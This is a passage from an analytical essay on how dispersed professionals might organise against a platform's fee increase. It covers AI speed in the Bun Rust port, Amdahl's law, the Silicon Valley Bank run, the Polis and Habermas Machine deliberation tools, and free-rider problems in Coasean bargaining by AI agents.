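The firm gains much more from speed if it can replace a defeated charge with a new one of the same size the next day. The professionals would need 90 days to remove each new charge, so they would pay on 90 days out of every 91. Each $2 million campaign would win them one day without a charge, worth $55,000. They would do better to spend the first 90 days winning a cap on the total the platform can take, because every later charge would have to fit under it.

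Speed also helps when the slower side can't undo a move. Within 90 days the platform could buy its only competitor and close it, and a lower fee later would not give the professionals back that alternative. It could sign exclusive contracts with the biggest clients, leaving a rival that opened in the fourth month with little work to offer. It could also add a clause requiring each professional to take disputes to private arbitration individually. US courts generally enforce such clauses, so by the time an association formed, its members might already have given up the right to sue together.

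In other disputes, something outside the firm sets the pace. Owners can approve a warehouse in an afternoon, but the builders may need two years, and the neighbors can use that time to organize. A firm that orders scarce parts has to wait for the supplier, however quickly it decided to order. A court gives both sides the same timetable, although a slow lawsuit helps the firm if it keeps collecting the disputed fee until the judgment.

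### An 11-day project and a three-year law

Software offers an example of how fast AI staff can work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, with 535,496 lines of code, to the programming language Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in 2025. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files and then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. Some copies wrote code, while others saw only the changes and looked for reasons they were wrong.

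Writing the new code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked at first. The copies then fixed about 16,000 errors to get the program to build, and worked through the failing tests. Eleven days after the start, every test passed and Sumner merged the result into Bun's main code. He estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices, and that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

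By that estimate, which comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, the port was 33 times as fast in calendar time. The job also suited AI unusually well, because Sumner wanted the new program to behave like the old one and could use more than a million automatic checks to see whether it did. He made the main decision himself, a few days in, when he saw how much of the test suite already passed.

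Getting the new code to users took longer. Anthropic began shipping it in Claude Code on June 17, 34 days after the merge. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that on July 19, 66 days after the merge, Bun's latest full release was still the old version from May 12. By then the Bun team had run 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. If a manual port had needed the same 66 days after its merge, the AI project as a whole would have been less than six times as fast.

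Public decisions take much longer. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair, first met in October 2016 and spent five weekends on the country's abortion law. A parliamentary committee then studied its recommendations, and voters decided the matter in a referendum in May 2018, 19 months after the first meeting. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties starting later. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months after the proposal. Legislators had fallen behind without anyone trying to outpace them, and they had to add such rules to a bill they were already negotiating.

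### What AI can take out of a 90-day cycle

AI can shorten the parts of public deliberation that consist of reading and writing. In 2025 the British government reported that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into nearly the same themes that officials found. Such tools save officials a good deal of reading, but they don't shorten the consultation period, because people need time to hear about a proposal and think about it.

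Suppose the association's 90 days break down like this:

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the charge and work out its effect | 5 | 1 |
| Draft possible responses | 10 | 1 |
| Let members read, discuss and comment | 30 | 30 |
| Summarize comments and write a proposal | 15 | 1 |
| Announce and hold a vote | 20 | 20 |
| Negotiate with the firm | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 63 |

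AI does 30 days of work in three, but the whole cycle is only 1.4 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a process by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is a third and s is 10. Even if s were infinite, 60 days would remain.

The association could shorten the cycle further by giving its members less time. If their assistants alerted them at once, two weeks of discussion and a one-week vote might be enough, and the cycle would fall to 34 days. Deliberation tools, which draft statements that most members can accept, might also shorten the discussion. But the association needs its members to honor the result, and those who were busy or away during the vote may not feel bound by it. People accept decisions they dislike partly because they had a fair chance to influence them. The platform's owners don't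 need that kind of consent from their AI staff.

But the firm has slow steps too. At the busiest point, Claude was writing about 1,300 lines of Bun's code a minute, far more than Sumner could read. He relied on the tests, read some of the code himself and checked that the copies of Claude reviewing it were catching mistakes. The platform's owners have no such test for whether a new fee will drive away their best translators, so they must either take time to think it over or trust their AI staff's judgment.

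### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Separate people can sometimes act faster than an institution. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies, announced that it was selling securities and needed to raise capital. The next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, leaving the bank with a negative cash balance of $958 million, according to the California regulator's order (Fortune, 2023). Management expected another $100 billion to leave on March 10, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. The regulator closed the bank that day.

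In this case the central authority was the slower side. Federal Reserve supervisors had found weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk in three annual examinations, but they issued a formal finding only in November 2022, and the bank failed before they had finished lowering its rating. The Federal Reserve's review called their approach "too deliberative" and blamed a "consensus-driven environment", a phrase that could also describe an association that consults everyone.

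The depositors could move fast because each could act alone, without agreeing on a demand or waiting for a vote. For example, a company with $1 million in the bank had $250,000 of it covered by federal insurance. If a failure would cost it a fifth of the rest, or $150,000, and moving the money cost $150 in fees and staff time, the move was worth making once the chance of failure passed one in a thousand. The company kept the whole benefit of its own withdrawal, while someone who gives $20 to the fee campaign can expect a fifth of a cent back. Other people's withdrawals also made its own more urgent, because the bank might run out of cash.

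The depositors were also less dispersed than they might seem. The bank's ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion, according to S&P Global, nearly a third of what customers tried to withdraw that day. The Federal Reserve's review, which The Stack quotes, describes a concentrated network of investors and technology firms that withdrew "in a coordinated manner".

Runs at other banks in the following days were similar. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used confidential records of payments between banks to identify runs at 22 banks. The value of outgoing payments rose much more than their number, so a few large depositors must have moved most of the money. Activity on the run days looked normal in a payment system that mostly handles smaller sums. This fits the same explanation, since most ordinary savers are under the insurance limit and had nothing to gain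 by rushing.

Public news seems to have led depositors at different banks to leave at the same time, without an organizer telling them to. *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that 82% of the banks that suffered runs had publicly traded shares, compared with 37% of the others. On March 10, most of the money left after officials announced Silicon Valley Bank's failure. But many banks with equally weak finances had no run, so the news does not fully explain who fled.

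The run on Silicon Valley Bank took hours, while runs in 2008 took days, and the Federal Reserve's review attributed the difference to social media, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*. Cipriani and colleagues mention a counterargument, that the wire transfers behind fast runs were already widely used by 1984. AI assistants that watch the news and move their owners' money could make future runs faster and bring smaller customers into them.

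The case does not show that dispersed people can quickly do something that requires agreement. Depositors can only withdraw their money, and together they may destroy a bank that most of them would have preferred to keep. They also had somewhere to move the money. In a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues find that it went to the largest banks or out of the banking system. A professional who leaves the platform may lose her reviews and clients, and she gains nothing by leaving before the others. If a good rival let her bring her reviews, the threat of mass departure might make the firm back down within days.

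### Committees and automatic triggers

Preparation made a large difference in the bank runs. Liberty Street Economics reports that nearly all the banks that suffered runs borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, lenders that their member banks own jointly, and that three quarters ended the week with more cash than before. Silicon Valley Bank had no workable plan for raising cash in a crisis.

A slow population can also make some of its decisions before it needs them. The professionals could elect a committee once a year and authorize it to spend a fixed budget and negotiate for them. The election might take 90 days, but the committee could answer a new charge in two days. The US government relied on similar standing authority when it responded to the bank runs. On March 12, two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Federal Reserve created an emergency lending program under powers that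 Congress had given it long before. Banks had about $74 billion in loans from the program by April 19, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

Standing authority does not guarantee speed. The bank's supervisors had powers too, but a shift in policy had put a heavier burden of proof on them, and staff became reluctant to escalate problems. An association's members may instead worry that a committee able to act in two days could accept a bad deal just as quickly. Most members have little reason to study what the committee does, so they may find out late. They could limit the damage by giving it a small budget and a list of things it may not give away. If members delegated these decisions to their AI assistants instead, and most of the assistants ran on one model, the whole membership might accept the same bad deal.

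An automatic trigger removes even the committee's two-day delay. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, so nobody has to decide in the moment that prices are falling too fast. The professionals could agree that if the platform's total charges rise by more than $100 in a year, the association will immediately ask its members to stop taking new jobs there. A trigger tied to one named fee would not cover a new charge under another name, and even a trigger tied to the total would let the firm raise its charges by $99. The request would go out automatically, but it would work only if members complied.

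### Making the firm wait

A waiting period slows the firm down. Companies that plan a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, which gives officials time to object before the deal closes. A 2019 EU regulation required platforms to give business users at least 15 days' notice of changes to their terms.

Notice helps most against a firm that replaces each defeated charge the next day. If the association needs D days to win and the firm must give N days' notice of every new charge, the firm collects for this share of the time:

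(D − N) ÷ (D + 1), as long as N is less than D

With a 90-day campaign, the firm collects 99% of the time if it gives no notice, 82% with 15 days' notice and 33% with 60. Each $2 million campaign of that length pays for itself once the notice period reaches about 36 days. If AI cut the association's cycle to 63 days, the firm would collect less than 5% of the time with 60 days' notice.

A notice rule would also delay price cuts and measures against fraud, unless it exempted them. It would cover only the changes it names, so the platform could keep its fee the same and show clients fewer of the professionals who refuse to buy advertising. Notice also does little for people who have no association ready to act during the notice period.

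Where no waiting period applies, opponents can ask a court for an injunction, an order that can stop the firm while the case proceeds. In US federal courts they must show, among other things, that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Judges usually consider lost money reparable because the losing side can pay it back, so the professionals would probably not get an injunction against a $200 fee. They would have a better chance of stopping the platform from deleting their reviews or buying its only rival. Injunctions are therefore easiest to get against moves that are hard to undo, which are also the moves where the firm's speed does the most damage.

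One professional can apply for an injunction without waiting for the others, and an AI assistant could make the application cheaper to prepare. She may still have to post a bond to cover the firm's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. If a sale is due to close the next day, a federal judge can block it with a temporary order, but the order generally lasts only 14 days unless the court extends it. She needs her evidence ready for a full hearing before it expires.

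## How well do AI deliberation tools settle disagreement?

The professionals have not yet agreed on what to ask the platform for, and deliberation tools might help them find common ground. Polis finds statements that different camps already support, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes new ones.

### How Polis maps opinions

Polis is open-source software that became known through Taiwan's Sunflower protest movement and through vTaiwan, a consultation program that used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) explains how Polis works and analyzes 119 conversations with a median of 332 participants. An organizer writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but can't reply to anyone else's.

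Polis places participants on a map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides the map into two to five groups. To find statements that every group supports, it multiplies the shares of each group that agree, a measure called "group informed consensus". For example, if the votes split 100 professionals into groups of 80 and 20, a demand that wins 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one has 78% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A demand that wins 60% of each group scores 0.36, so Polis ranks it higher.

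The opinion groups Polis reports depend on its software as well as on the votes. As votes arrive, Polis updates its previous map instead of starting again. When Gelauff recalculated from the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Polis always divides voters into at least two groups, even if they broadly agree, and never more than five. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation that found five opinion groups, so the limit may have hidden others.

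Polis also chooses which statements people see, by a lottery in which each statement's weight is

[(1 − p) × a × (E + 1) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes so far, a and p are the shares of agree and pass votes (adjusted for small vote counts), and E is larger for statements that separate the groups. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone opposes. This weighting may partly explain why four in five statements in the conversations drew more agreement than disagreement. A software fault switched it off from March 2025 to July 2026.

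Organizers have influence too. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. The rejections don't necessarily mean that they suppressed dissent, because people who saw a statement before organizers rejected it tended to pass on it rather than oppose it.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who debate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

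1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts 16 group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements.
4. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
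5. Each person criticizes the winning statement in private. The system writes revised versions, and the group ranks them again.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose five professionals rank three demands like this:

| Professionals | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Old fee back | Cap on total charges | Faster payment |
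| 2 | Faster payment | Cap on total charges | Old fee back |
| 1 | Cap on total charges | Old fee back | Faster payment |

The cap beats each of the other demands by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one person put it first. If the majorities run in a circle, the method judges each statement by its strongest chain of victories, measuring a chain's strength by its narrowest win. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system counts rankings because adding up scores would let people gain influence by exaggerating how much they liked or disliked a draft.

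### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators were amateurs who received some training and a bonus for every winning statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. Neither the AI nor the mediators revised their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but did not detect a difference in how fairly the AI's and the mediators' statements summarized the group's opinions. The AI took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

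Criticism improved the statements. Participants chose the revised version over the original about two thirds of the time, and a separate experiment found that revisions did better when the system could read the criticisms. The first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to the average size of the minority, and the revisions raised that weight to 36%.

The researchers also measured whether people changed their minds. Their index is the gap between the shares of a group that agree and disagree with a position, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The index rose by about eight points on average, as it would if one person in every five groups joined the majority. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

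People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, which suggests that mediation caused the convergence. It may not matter much whether the mediator is an AI, because groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement.

Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the British population, over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making asylum easier. Views on Brexit, which people had presumably settled long before, did not change. Unlike most real assemblies, this one heard no expert testimony.

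The experiments recorded positions immediately before and after the discussions, so they can't show whether the new views lasted. They also tested only small groups. In groups of five, the professionals would produce 20,000 separate statements, which somebody would still have to reconcile. A newer model could read a thousand opinions at once, but this is only a projection.

### Whether consensus is the right target

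Most later work on the Habermas Machine has questioned its aim rather than repeated the experiments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should steer people towards consensus. In the same review, Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimize, which data to train on and how to combine votes builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler, Evans and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a designer could adjust the voting rule to amplify minorities.

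The model may also shape opinion through its wording. The 2024 study checked whether statements that leaned towards "agree" drew groups in that direction, and found no evidence that they did. But the check rated each text only on a scale from no to yes, and a statement could fall in the middle of that scale because it left out the point people were arguing about.

The participants also never met. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure a very controlled form of deliberation with no direct interaction, and Tessler and colleagues accept that it may forgo the relationships people build in person. This is a real drawback for an association, because its members will need to work together after they agree.

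### Choosing several statements fairly

If the professionals elect a committee to negotiate, they might prefer to give it five statements that represent the range of members' views instead of a single statement. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes a method for this and tries it on the opinions of 100 people. A language model predicts how much a given person would agree with a given statement, and writes a new statement that a group of a given size would agree with most. The method uses the model to look for the statement that 20 people would support most strongly, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the rest until it has five statements.

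The method builds on a standard called *justified representation*. If n people choose k statements, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement, at least one member must approve of a chosen statement. With 100,000 professionals and five statements, the standard protects groups of 20,000 or more. It is weak because one satisfied member is enough, and because a group of 15,000 translators has no protection even if they all agree. The paper strengthens the standard by matching each person to a chosen statement and using degrees of agreement. Under the stronger version, there can be no group of at least n/k people who all rate the same unchosen statement at or above a given level and all rate their matched statements below it.

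This guarantee is mathematical, and according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), no other method of this kind had one. But it assumes that the model answers the queries perfectly, as the method's 2025 sequel acknowledges. If the model misjudges what translators think, it can leave them out without breaking any rule. The five statements may also contradict one another, in which case the committee would know what members want but still have to choose.

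Gelauff cites a randomized trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants felt that a summary from a social choice method represented them better than one from Polis.

### Public trials in Kentucky and California

Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, used Polis to plan for 2050. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that nearly 8,000 people posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes between February 14 and March 17, 2025. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the ideas by theme in minutes. About a tenth of the city's residents took part. The county's chief executive told PBS that an ordinary town hall draws 23 people.

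Participants agreed far more about goals than about means. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), from the county's planning initiative, BG 2050, finds strong support for sidewalks, farmland protection and affordable housing, but more mixed opinion on rent regulation, mandates and projects that need large tax increases. Polis never makes residents choose between statements, so they can vote for better roads and against the tax that would pay for them.

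MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called the government's response the real test. Volunteer groups combined the results with their own ideas, and BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented nine priorities to the county's governing body in April 2026, including riverfront development, a universal childcare system and a shared story about the region. The votes will also inform the county's 2027 comprehensive plan. The results did influence the agenda, though their influence is hard to separate from that of the local leaders who began the planning in 2023.

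California's program, Engaged California, has moved more slowly towards decisions. Its first pilot asked survivors of the Los Angeles fires what they needed, and drew more than 2,500 comments and 3,977 votes, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. That pilot led to 19 recommendations for government. In the second pilot, the state used AI to sort more than 2,500 ideas from its own employees, but the agency dropped its plan to rank them because the data couldn't support a ranking.

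The third consultation, on AI itself, opened to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists its most popular themes as holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting AI's strain on people and the environment, and setting rules for safe use. The state says these will "help guide" policy. They are broad aims, like those that drew agreement in Kentucky, and a legislator would still have to decide who pays for which harms.

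### Who takes part, and who can cheat

People who volunteer for a consultation may differ from those who don't. For this reason, California planned a second phase in which a smaller representative group would meet for live forums, according to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate*. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a national project modeled on Bowling Green's that recruited about 2,500 people in total, with participants from every congressional district.

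People also spend little time taking part. In Gelauff's data, the median first visit lasted four minutes and included 28 votes, and only about 8.5% of participants are known to have come back. *Habermolt* (2026) explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Any agreement would then be among the representatives, and each person would have to trust that their representative had understood them.

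Polis identifies participants by a browser cookie, so one person can vote many times. Gelauff excluded two conversations from the analysis over doubts about their votes. If the first five voters pass on a new statement, the lottery that picks which statements to show gives it about 1,300 times less weight than a similar statement with five agree votes. The platform could use a handful of accounts to bury the professionals' demand for a fee cap before most of them had seen it, at least while the weighting is switched on. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to combine participants' rankings, stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, but it can't detect that two of the five participants are the same person.

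### Agreement with a text

Tessler and colleagues describe common ground as a precursor to collective action, but neither their study nor the Polis trials measured whether agreement leads people to contribute. In the study, paid participants rated and ranked statements and reported their positions, while the Polis trials recorded clicks. The 56% preference, the eight-point rise and the million votes in Bowling Green all measure how people responded to a text. Ranking the cap on charges first takes a professional a few minutes and shows only that she prefers that demand to the others.

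## Does agreement stop people from free riding?

Suppose the deliberation tools work, and all 100,000 professionals endorse the same campaign against the fee increase. Olson argued that even a unanimous group may fail to act. But agreement is enough when no member can gain by ignoring it while everyone else keeps it.

### Choosing together and paying together

Two translators, Ana and Ben, want to protest by turning down jobs on the same day. If they pick the same day, each saves $100 in fees. If they pick different days, the platform doesn't notice. The table gives Ana's gain first and Ben's second.

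| | Ben picks Monday | Ben picks Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks Monday | $100, $100 | $0, $0 |
| Ana picks Thursday | $0, $0 | $100, $100 |

If two people want to protest on the same day, a single message is enough to settle which day, because once they agree on Monday, neither gains anything by protesting on Thursday instead. Economists call this a coordination problem, and AI assistants should be good at solving it.

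Now suppose that each can pay $100 towards a complaint, and that every $100 paid cuts both translators' fees by $70.

| | Ben pays | Ben doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ana pays | $40, $40 | −$30, $70 |
| Ana doesn't pay | $70, −$30 | $0, $0 |

Ana and Ben would both rather gain $40 each than nothing, so they will readily agree to pay. But whatever Ben does, Ana ends up $30 better off if she keeps her $100. If she believes Ben's promise, she can expect to gain $70 at his expense by breaking her own.

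The fee campaign has the same structure. If its chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised, and the plan is for everyone to give $20, one professional faces these outcomes:

| | Everyone else pays | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | Gains $180 | Loses $19.998 |
| She doesn't pay | Gains $199.998 | $0 |

In either column, she is $19.998 better off if she doesn't pay. A deliberation tool that raised support for the campaign from 60% to 100% would leave these figures unchanged.

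### Krier's bargaining agents

AI agents might also bargain for their owners, as Seb Krier proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbor could strike a private deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. The *Coase theorem*, which others drew from this work, holds that voluntary bargaining captures all possible gains when property rights are clear, everyone has full information and negotiation costs nothing. *Transaction costs*, the expense of finding the other parties, negotiating and enforcing the deal, usually hinder such deals.

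Krier thinks personal agents could remove most of these costs. An agent that knows its owner has a child with asthma could charge diesel trucks for using the street, and a truck's agent could pay or choose another route. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a bargaining coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a single price for accepting the increase. He calls this a digital union and says it solves the collective action problem instantly. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) cites similar speculation among economists about a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents make the transaction costs of tailored agreements very low.

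The factory example works partly because the residents are selling their consent, which the factory needs, and each of them gets paid. If the factory already had the right to pollute, the residents would have to raise money to pay it not to, and each could leave that to the neighbors. Krier says that who starts with a right determines who ends up richer, and he leaves that choice to democratic politics. The choice also determines which problem the group faces. Sellers risk a *holdout*, someone who demands an excessive price for their consent, while buyers risk free riders. The platform can raise its fee without the professionals' consent, so they are in the buyers' position.

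Most of Krier's safeguards deal with holdouts. He suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it price. Krier argues that homeowners do best by reporting honestly, because everyone gets the same payout and an inflated figure may kill the deal. But a homeowner whose figure sets the price can gain by inflating it. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000, and the developer would pay up to $240,000 in total. The lowest equal payment that all three would accept is $50,000 each. The third homeowner could claim $80,000 instead and get it.

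Krier also proposes a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price each person claims. At 2% a year, the extra $30,000 would cost the third homeowner $600 a year, which deters bluffing if developers rarely come along. He also says that people who block a project should compensate everyone who loses by it. Collecting that compensation requires power over people who never agreed to pay. Krier's proposal keeps a state to define rights and enforce contracts, but a professional who ignores the fee campaign has signed no contract for the state to enforce.

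### Deciding whether to come to the table

Olson returned to the problem with the economist Avinash Dixit in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000). They argued that defenders of the theorem had overlooked part of what "voluntary" means: before any bargaining begins, each person decides alone whether to take part. Those who do can bargain at no cost and hold one another to the result, but they can't bind anyone who stayed away.

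For example, five agencies might each save $40,000 if a campaign costing $100,000 succeeded. The agencies that join will run the campaign if their combined savings exceed its cost, and they will split the bill equally. Two agencies would save only $80,000 together, so at least three must join.

| Other agencies that join | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $0 | $0 |
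| 2 | $6,667 | $0 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

An agency gains by joining only if exactly two others join. If exactly three agencies join, the campaign goes ahead and none of the five has a reason to switch. But every agency would rather be one of the two that stay out. If they can't settle who joins, and all join with the same probability, joining and staying out pay equally well when that probability is about 27%. At least three agencies then join only 13% of the time, and each agency can expect to gain about $2,500, compared with $20,000 if all five joined.

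In Dixit and Olson's model, outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient one. The agencies' position is fragile too. If joining took $400 of staff time, 1% of what each agency could save, joining would pay less than staying out, however likely each of the others was to join. All five would then stay out unless they could choose which three would join. AI agents that cut the $400 to a few cents would only bring the chance back to 13%.

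In the full fee campaign, 10,000 members paying $200 each would only break even, so at least 10,001 must join for members to come out ahead. If exactly 10,001 join, each pays $199.98 and gains two cents overall, while the other 89,999 professionals gain $200 each without paying. Almost nobody has a reason to join, even though the members can enforce their agreement perfectly.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a related argument about firms that replace workers with AI. In its model, each firm's automation harms other firms through the product market, so firms collectively automate more than is good for them. Free negotiation doesn't solve this, because each firm still gains by automating more. The paper adds that Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down when many parties are involved.

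### When outsiders can buy in later

A defender of Coase can object that the theorem requires clear property rights, and nobody owns a lower fee. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) addresses this objection by looking at goods whose owners can keep others out, and still finds free riding.

In their example, two families live on an island without electricity. Each values a high-quality cable at 24 and a low-quality one at 20, and the cables cost 32 and 25. If the families split the cost of the better cable, they gain 8 each. But suppose family A refuses to contribute, knowing that once family B has a cable, B will gain by selling A access, and that they will split the value of that access equally. B then gains 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the better cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheaper one, so it buys the cheaper one. A gains 10, more than the 8 it would have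 gained by cooperating.

| | Family B joins | Family B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Family A joins | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| Family A stays out | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |

When one family joins, the other does better by staying out, so the efficient outcome in the top left isn't stable. The example is based on a house that one of the two economists used to rent on such an island near Stockholm, where the landlord declined to share the cost of a cable with the neighbor.

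Keeping an association's gains for members does less to stop free riding if outsiders can buy access later. Suppose the professionals' association negotiates a members-only discount. If latecomers can join cheaply once the discount exists, each professional has a reason to wait. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's model for larger groups, when outsiders can keep 60% of the value of the access they buy later, a member of any group of four or more does better by leaving if everyone else stays. An AI assistant that negotiates well for an outsider might increase that share.

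The result depends on people being able to ignore every offer for as long as they like, without making one themselves. Ellingsen and Paltseva concede that the ban on making an offer is debatable. A personal agent could make it easy to keep refusing to listen, because its owner could instruct it to ignore all offers until the cable was in place.

### What each member knows about herself

Krier's agents also need to know what a deal is worth to each person, and people may not want to reveal it. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies proposals that need everyone's consent when each person alone knows how much she would gain or lose. It proves that under very mild conditions, if people's values are independent of one another, the probability that the group approves an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows.

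Suppose a campaign for faster payment costs $50 per professional. It is worth $200 to those who work on the platform full time and $40 to those who work part time. Half work full time, but nobody can tell which ones. Two professionals can still agree to run the $100 campaign if at least one of them claims to be full time. If only one does, she pays $60 and the other pays $40. If both do, they pay $50 each. A full-timer who pretends to work part time saves $10 if the other is full time. If the other is part time, there is no campaign, and she loses the $140 she would have gained. The two cases are equally likely, so she does better by telling the truth.

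With 100,000 professionals, one false claim has almost no effect on whether the campaign goes ahead. Part-timers will pay at most $40, so a full-timer can claim to be part-time and pay $40. If full-timers do this, the campaign raises at most about $40 a head, $10 less than it needs, although the result is worth $120 to the average member.

AI assistants could help, since they may know how much each user works. If they disclosed this truthfully to one another, the campaign could ask full-timers for more. But Krier wants each assistant to be its owner's "tireless, personal advocate" and to keep her profile private, and a loyal advocate would report $40. The difficulty is smaller when values are easy to observe. For example, everyone on the platform knows that the fee increase costs each member $200.

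Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, worked out the best that any organization could do when members have private information and success requires some fraction of them to take on the burden of participating. They required that members have no reason to lie to the organization or disobey it. Groups of limited size do substantially better with the best organization than with none. In very large groups, success becomes either certain or impossible, depending on how fast the required fraction falls as the group grows. For the fee campaign, that rate again depends on whether the platform spends more on its defense as its membership grows.

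### Shared goods and dispersed wealth

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the free-rider problem to a very rich future society. A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. In the note's opening example, each of a million people owns a galaxy and values a private use of it a thousand times as much as a shared use. When they choose separately, everyone chooses the private use. If they all switched together, each would get a million times as much of the shared good as one galaxy provides, and would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

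This looks like an argument for spreading wealth widely, and Forethought makes it one, but only on the condition that people can coordinate. Its formulas show why. Suppose people's satisfaction rises with the square root of spending, and the satisfaction they get from a given amount of shared spending is a tenth of what they get from the same private spending. The shares of total wealth that go to the shared good are then:

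| Who decides | Share spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| One owner | 1% |
| 100 equal owners, each deciding alone | 0.01% |
| 100 equal owners who coordinate | 50% |

The 100 separate owners do worst because each still has many private wants to satisfy and gets only a small part of the benefit from their own contribution. The single owner has money left after satisfying one person's wants. The pattern changes if people devote a fixed share of their budget to shared goods whatever the price, as Forethought thinks many do today. In that case, neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth makes a difference. One owner may also choose a shared good that nobody else would have chosen.

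Forethought was at first optimistic that advanced AI would let people fund public goods through voluntary contracts, but then found the free-rider problem harder to solve than it expected. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs gives each person a reason to sign, but one careless or stubborn person can block it. A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can survive a few refusals, but then each person may hope to be in the other 10%.

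In one of its calculations, 1,000 people can each sign a contract to pay $1 for a good worth $9 to each of them, and the contract takes effect only if at least 900 sign. Each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time. Among 100 million people, it takes effect 99% of the time if success is worth $90,000 to each signer per dollar paid, but almost never if it is worth $900. These figures assume that everybody is self-interested and signs with the same probability, so real groups would probably succeed more often.

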